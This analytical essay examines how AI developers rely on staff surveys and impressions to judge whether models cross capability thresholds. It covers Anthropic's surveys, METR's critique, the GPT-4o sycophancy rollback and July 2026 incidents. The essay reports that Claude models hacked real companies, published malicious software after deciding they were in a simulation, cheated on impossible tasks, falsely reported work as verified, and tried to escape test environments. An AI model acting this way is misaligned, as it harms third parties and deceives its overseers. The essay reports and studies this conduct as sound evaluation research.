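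The same people estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% (1.3 times as much work) to 700% (eight times as much), with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Some of this variation is presumably real, because jobs differ. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic worried that heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, though it also recognised that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

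Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and it already had the required security in place. A wrong answer from the survey would therefore have changed little here.

### From Claude Opus 4 to the later cards

In May 2025, Anthropic was already unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for weapons-related risks, and it took the precautions anyway. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, in November 2025, it wrote that confidently ruling out its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". That card, too, included an internal survey.

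Anthropic decided in advance that its staff survey would count as evidence that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their productivity gain below threefold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a model could easily pass this test and still be over the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it could. He still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.5, because he assumed some continuity with earlier models and knew METR's results.

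His objection is stronger when people answer a survey about their own area. A researcher who says no and an engineer who says yes may both be right because they are describing different jobs, so a majority of no answers would not show that the engineer is wrong about her own job.

Anthropic set no rule for Opus 4.6, though it said it would expect many people in most or all areas to say yes about a model that had crossed the threshold. The first answers would have satisfied the old majority rule on replacement. But if the people who expected a replacement within three months count as saying yes, 5 of 16 (31%) said yes, which is above Greenblatt's cutoff of a quarter.

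Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview in April. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had in February, but it did not follow up this time. The uncorrected count is rougher, but nobody has adjusted it in one direction.

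The uncorrected share of worrying answers went from 31% for Opus 4.6 to 28% for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic described Mythos Preview as far more capable. Because so few people were surveyed, the 95% intervals run from about 11% to 59% for Opus 4.6 and from about 10% to 53% for Mythos Preview, and even a large real change could have gone undetected. Staff may also have come to expect more of a junior researcher as the models took over the easier parts of the job.

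By April, however, the survey didn't need to establish as much, because the threshold was now replacing the whole research staff or dramatically accelerating progress. A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, so a "no" to the survey question is evidence that the model hasn't met the first part of the threshold, but a "yes" doesn't necessarily mean it has crossed the threshold.

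| Model | Date of card | Staff survey | How Anthropic describes the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes, with a majority rule | Confident rule-out is getting harder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 people | More tenuous than for any previous model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 people | Less confident than for any prior model |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | None | Earlier analysis of Mythos Preview still covers it |
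| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No section on one | Not close to replacing researchers |

Anthropic ran no new survey for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model less capable than Mythos Preview and applied its earlier conclusion. It made a new assessment of Mythos 5, which was more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic again named daily use by staff as the most significant factor, though it no longer counted staff views in a survey. It supported this with examples of failures and unpublished internal measures of acceleration. As it had for Mythos Preview, it also cited outside testing by METR.

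### METR's review

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR, which saw the survey questions and some other unpublished material, agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

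METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. One objection graded significant is about the survey's answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 45% and people who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of them thought it likely, even though their shared estimate would have meant a serious risk. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

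METR also doubts that staff are calibrated (that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time), because developers in its own trials misjudged whether AI made them faster. It is especially sceptical of people's guesses about how much a model could do with better tools when they haven't used the model for long.

METR regards the survey's framing as a minor problem. Anthropic had put the safety level in the title and told staff at the top that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thinks this could have led people to understate what the model could do, though a worried employee might conceivably have overstated it instead. METR didn't measure the effect, but neutral wording would have no downside.

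METR also considered the small sample and the one-sided follow-up minor issues. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The published "0 of 16" was wrong in one respect, because one of the five never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR rated this a significant issue and would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. It also noted that staff had considered only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, a word the Risk Report left out. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote a second version of its review that assumes the corrections, but it recommends the original.

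Even a perfect survey on this question would have missed an AI system that could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers. Such a system might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development.

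METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible reports of it automating such research. METR also relied on unpublished details from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes. If METR had had only the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

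Months of public use are good evidence here, because many outsiders tried the model with their own tools, and anyone who had automated a field of research would have had good reason to announce it. But this evidence is available only after release, and a company runs the survey because it has to decide before then. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so waiting would not have produced this evidence.

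Anthropic has answered its critics mostly by conceding points. It had already called such reports subjective and predicted that surveys like this would become much more ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, largely agreed with METR and Greenblatt. He thought the release was correct but the process behind it was breaking down. When critics repeatedly accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, they are relying on other evidence, and the survey adds little support for it.

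METR's review was a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't. Reviews like this aren't yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What "four times as productive" could mean

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI, and their answers averaged about fourfold. Anthropic argued that this was not close to the dramatic acceleration the threshold is meant to catch, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so faster staff don't produce equally fast progress. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. It added that when it looked into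 early claims of major research contributions by the model, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders can't tell what the figure means. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists several things that "productivity uplift" might refer to:

- AI helps as much as if everyone did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.
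- AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many staff of the same quality.
- Without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long.
- AI does a certain fraction of the work, such as writing most of the code.

The gain can differ greatly between these meanings. Suppose an engineer asks a model for twenty charts that would each take her an hour to draw by hand. She has gained about half a working week on the third meaning, but almost nothing on the first if she wouldn't otherwise have made the charts and they don't tell her much. A respondent who hasn't been told which meaning to use can honestly give either answer.

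Redwood Research also offers a rough model of how a speed-up on the first meaning affects AI progress:

P = (2/3)·L^a + 1/3

L is how many times faster the staff work, P is how many times faster AI progresses, and a is how much research depends on labour instead of computing power for experiments. The model assumes that about two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. Redwood Research's central value for a is 0.55, but it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the consequences.

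| How much faster staff work | a = 0.3 | a = 0.55 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's own guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times (the survey figure, taken literally) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 30 times | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

Taken literally, a fourfold productivity gain would bring the company close to doubling the pace of progress, or past that if a is 0.7. Anthropic's claim that doubling would take roughly a fortyfold gain is hard to reconcile with the central column, where a 5.3-fold gain is enough. The claim is closer to the column for 0.3, in which computing power matters most, but even there a 21-fold gain would be enough. Redwood Research has low confidence in its guess of 1.55, and the formula is only an approximation. Still, interpretations of the answers differ enough to change whether a model is judged to be anywhere near the threshold.

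Redwood Research still wants such surveys, because it thinks the views of employees, managers and leaders are among the best available evidence on acceleration, especially for a model the public can't use. It would survey people who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and have thought about forecasting, even if they don't represent the staff as a whole. It also wants an outside party to run the same survey at several companies. METR recommends a larger sample. The better choice depends on how similar the respondents' mistakes are.

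### How many opinions sixteen answers contain

Staff have advantages as judges of new models. They know what a junior researcher does all week, including the parts that no test covers, such as deciding which of two requests matters more, and they try the model on that work every day. If a model could take over a junior colleague's whole job, more than a few of them would very likely notice. Surveys are also quick, and they can reveal strengths or weaknesses that test designers hadn't thought of.

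Agreement among staff at one company is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use the same tools, read the same internal messages and hear the same stories about the model. If the company's standard harness limits a model's performance, they will all underrate the model.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n people each make an estimate, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

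n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

If the answers of 16 colleagues have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, together they provide as much information as 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6 independent answers.

| Correlation between errors | 16 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The correlation of 0.6 is only an example, and the real one could well be lower, because people who all thought alike wouldn't give estimates ranging from 30% to 700%. The respondents could still share an error, though. If everyone's estimate were too low by the same factor, the ratio of the highest to the lowest would be unchanged.

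Suppose each person gives the right answer about a model 80% of the time, whether or not it has crossed the line. If sixteen independent people all said no, their answers would shift the odds by a factor of 4¹⁶, or more than four billion. With the equivalent of only 1.6 independent judges, the factor would be roughly 4^1.6, or about nine. Someone who had put the chance that the model had crossed the line at one in ten should then lower it to a little over 1%. A unanimous survey could therefore still be useful evidence, but it would be much weaker than sixteen independent answers.

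The table shows that asking more people, as METR advises, adds almost no information when the correlation between answers is 0.6, even if the number rises from 16 to 100. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would more than double the information from the original 16. A company could try to do that by collecting answers before staff discuss the model, and by including people who use different tools or work elsewhere. Larger samples would still help METR with its other purpose, learning how views vary between kinds of work.

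### Today's work and three months of better tools

In a single question, Anthropic asked staff to judge both whether the model could already do a junior researcher's work and how much better it would be with improved tools. These judgements differ in how well they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

Staff get good feedback on much of what a model does today. In one case from the Opus 4.8 card, a user told the model to watch a set of proposed code changes and fix any failures. The model kept reporting that it was doing so after its monitoring had stopped, and the user kept finding the failures first. In a case from the Mythos 5 card, the model declared a new software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error. When the problem was discovered, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Anthropic took the Mythos 5 example from a sample of 886 uses, in which it counted 41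 cases of the model stating an unverified guess as fact and 16 of it reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't. People who see this behaviour every week can learn to recognise it.

Judging the whole job is harder, because a week-long project gives only one result a week and nobody gives the same project to a new employee for comparison. A list of the model's failures also lacks a comparison, because Anthropic didn't publish a matching list for its junior staff. Anthropic's view that nobody would tolerate such conduct from an employee is plausible for the worst cases. Still, judgements about present work partly meet both conditions, especially when the work is short and easy to check.

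The forecast about better tools meets neither condition well. A model's performance with today's scaffold is an unreliable cue to its performance with a better one. Anthropic saw this when it tested Opus 4.6 on the kernel task it later gave Mythos Preview. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speed-up, just short of the threshold for eight hours of skilled human work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold, well past the threshold for 40 hours. An employee who had used only the standard scaffold could not have sensed this from experience. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might have abilities it could not show with current tools.

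Staff also can't learn from such forecasts, because newer models arrive before anyone can test the forecasts. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, and staff had an early version of Mythos Preview by February 24. Probably nobody then spent the rest of the three months improving tools for the older model. The "unlikely" answers were probably right, since in April Anthropic didn't think the stronger model could replace its researchers either, though that judgment was largely another impression from the same workplace.

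Anthropic could make the second judgement easier to learn by testing it on a small scale. For example, it could give a few engineers two weeks to improve a new model's harness, and ask staff beforehand to predict how many of a fixed set of jobs the model would then complete. Staff would learn the result while they were still using the model.

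## Case reports of impressions that proved right or wrong

Surveys and experiments rarely follow an impression to a decision and its result. Three published cases do, although in the third the company relied heavily on tests as well as on its staff's impressions.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The April update, released on the 24th and 25th, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

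Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The scored tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it.

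By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback on the testers' impression therefore came within three days of the first rollout. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other checks missed. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the vibe checks.

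The A/B test was also a weaker check than it looked, because its results included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added similar ratings to the rewards it used in training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. The testers were judging the model against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, so their opinion was probably more independent of the training than the users' ratings.

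Klein treats noticing an anomaly as a mark of real expertise, even if the expert, like his fire lieutenant, can't say what is wrong. The GPT-4o testers may have noticed an anomaly in this way. They were experienced model designers and presumably knew the earlier versions well. Flattery changes the tone of a conversation, which users observe directly, so a person could easily sense the change before finding the word for it.

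But "slightly off" would fit almost any fault, and would have looked just as perceptive if the update had turned out cold, evasive or long-winded. The testers may only have noticed that the model had changed, as it does with every update. OpenAI also wrote its account after it knew what the fault was, which made it easy to read a complaint about tone as a complaint about flattery. Notes the testers made before the launch would help settle this. A note such as "It agrees with me too readily" would be much better evidence that they had recognized the flattery than "off".

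OpenAI learned that the testers were right only because it overruled them and released the update. If it had held the update back, it might have had no way to tell whether to trust the testers' vague complaint or the good scores.

### Early claims about Claude Mythos Preview

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Claude Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

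The claims and the checks all took place within the six weeks between the model's first internal use and its system card. Anthropic doesn't say how many claims there were or how long any one check took. It used the outcome as one of four reasons for concluding that the faster rise in its capability index didn't come from AI doubling the pace of research.

The people who made the claims were right that the model had done something useful, but they misjudged how much of the result would have existed without it, as METR's developers did. A researcher who watches a model produce a finding may not know that a colleague had already worked out the approach.

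Some shrinkage was to be expected even if staff had no tendency to overrate the model. People make a striking claim when a contribution looks unusually large, and a contribution can look large because it is large or because someone has misjudged it. If the errors are random and follow a normal distribution, as the true sizes do, then on average

true size = [V / (V + E)] × apparent size

with both sizes measured from the average contribution. V is the variance of the true sizes and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, a contribution that looks four units above average will really be about two units above it. The guess about Julie's university grades needs the same correction.

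Anthropic acknowledges that its focus on positive claims introduces some selection bias. Nobody reports rechecking the contributions that staff had dismissed as minor, and some of those may have been bigger than they looked. So this case is good evidence that first reports of a breakthrough need checking, but it can't establish that staff generally overrate a new model's work. Smaller contributions also supported the conclusion Anthropic was defending, so the missing numbers matter more.

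The outside researchers who gave the model their own unpublished problem thought it was a significant step up in real usefulness for research. It was easier to tell what the model had contributed in that test, because no colleague was working on the problem alongside it. But the task was unusually well suited to AI, with a clear goal and fairly fast feedback, so their impression and Anthropic's more sober findings could both be right.

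### Two system cards and the July incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, already had published system cards.

The system card for Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Natural 20's newsletter *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* summarises some of the card's findings on behaviour. When Anthropic gave the model tasks that were impossible to do honestly, it cheated 45% of the time. When it was also told not to cheat, it cheated 12.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.6. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

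Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic judged the alignment risk low and the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The assessment drew on automated tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and casual reports from staff who had tried it.

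Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access during the hacking exercises, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic reports that in four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package.

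Anthropic identified the incidents 99 days after it published the Opus 4.7 card and 45 days after it published the Mythos 5 card. The earliest incident dated from April, and all of them happened in the kind of exercise that Anthropic runs before release, so evidence about Opus 4.7 may have existed before its card came out.

The incidents don't contradict the judgement that risk was low, because that judgement mainly concerned catastrophes, and the break-ins were serious but far from catastrophic. The models were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The warning about reckless actions fits the incidents too, but it would fit almost any incident because it set no limit on the actions' severity. Anthropic said in September that the incidents were more severe than anything it had described in its cards, though not a new kind of misalignment.

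The ranking of Mythos 5 against earlier models was much less accurate. Anthropic simulated parts of the situation and tested eight models. An automated auditor ran the sessions and tried to bring out bad behaviour.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a simulated hacking exercise | Tried to get out of its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
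| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did serious harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8, which the card had ranked as its equal, and nearly four times as often as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which the card had ranked below it. The second column is weaker evidence against the ranking. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to escape, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own chart. The card's ranking summarised many kinds of test, so it may have been right on average and badly wrong about this kind of situation. The simulated rates should also be interpreted cautiously, because a model that dismissed the setting as fake was correct.

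Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The simulations suggest that break-ins were rare because few runs let a model reach real systems while leaving it no proper way to finish its task, rather than because the models were almost always well behaved.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on August 4. Mythos 5 had again taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it access, so a configuration mistake can't explain everything either.

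If the newsletter's figures are right, Opus 4.7's card contained a more specific warning that the model tended to cheat when it couldn't succeed honestly, and cheated much less when given a clear instruction. In the July incident, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, and its instructions didn't define which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. A careful reader of the card could have predicted some rule-breaking, but probably not that a real company would be the victim.

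Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5 on the same day it identified the incidents. The card relied on the earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The card's claim that Opus 5 had no new worrying traits has held up reasonably well, since Opus 5 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the simulations. But a finding that Opus 5 is no worse than Mythos 5 is less reassuring than it was before the incidents.

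### Which cases get published

All three cases are public because a company decided to write about them. An impression can have any of four outcomes, and companies have very different reasons to publish each one.

| | Trouble followed | No trouble followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone raised an alarm** | Sometimes published, as with GPT-4o | Rarely published |
| **Nobody raised an alarm** | Published if the trouble comes to light and the company discloses it, as with the July incidents | Not published as a case, though the release itself is public |

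Judging whether testers are skilled requires four numbers: how many flawed models they complained about, how many flawed models they didn't complain about, and the same two counts for sound models. Stories of complaints that proved right contribute only to the first number, which would be just as high for testers who complained about every model. Only the number of complaints about sound models would distinguish those testers from skilled ones. Klein's stories of firefighters whose intuitions proved right also leave out the false alarms.

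Even the GPT-4o testers nearly went unmentioned. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback and doesn't refer to them. They appear only in the longer account OpenAI published on May 2.

The early claims about Mythos Preview are an unusual case of a company publishing something like false alarms. If the model had been making major discoveries on its own, it would have been closer to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic had a reason to report that the claims were overstated, because this supported its decision. OpenAI has less reason to report the times its testers disliked an update that turned out to be fine.

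The bottom left cell is also incomplete. Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research suspects that other major laboratories have had similar incidents and haven't disclosed them, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. If he is right, the public record makes assessors at those companies look better than they are.

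### How many false alarms the GPT-4o testers could afford

Suppose that the testers examined N updates, that one of them caused trouble, and that they raised an alarm about that one and about f others. If they had picked the same number of updates at random, the chance of including the bad one would have been

(f + 1) / N

By the usual standard, their success would count as more than luck if this chance were 5% or less.

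| Updates examined, one of them bad | Most false alarms the testers could have raised |
|---|---|
| 5 | Even none would be too many |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 |

OpenAI had released five major updates. If April's was among them and was the only bad one, testers who flagged it and no others would still have had a 1 in 5 chance of doing so by guessing. These updates alone therefore couldn't establish the testers' skill, even if they had raised no false alarms. The testers would need to pick out the one bad update among 20, or correctly flag a second bad one. Testers who flagged both of two bad updates out of seven, and no others, would have had only a 1 in 21 chance of doing so by guessing.

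OpenAI's accounts of the episode don't give the number of testers or the number of false alarms for any period. Both are needed to judge how reliable the testers' impressions are, because in a large group somebody will usually have a complaint. If ten testers each independently have a 10% chance of feeling that a good update is off, at least one will feel it 65% of the time. The company would have to decide in advance how many complaints count as an alarm.

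Skilled testers can still raise too many false alarms to be given a veto. If five of 100 updates were bad, and testers flagged four of these and 19 of the 95 good ones, they would clearly have some skill, because picking 23 updates at random would catch at least four bad ones only about 1% of the time. But 19 of their 23 alarms would be false. Whether OpenAI should delay 19 good updates to stop four bad ones depends on how much harm a delay does and how much harm a bad update does in the days before the company withdraws it.

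OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals is a reasonable precaution, but testers' warnings will be harder to check if the updates they flag never reach users. OpenAI could recover some of this information in its planned "alpha" phase by giving volunteers some updates that testers flagged and some that they didn't, without saying which were which. It would have to measure specific faults such as sycophancy, since users in April's trial liked the version that OpenAI later had to withdraw.
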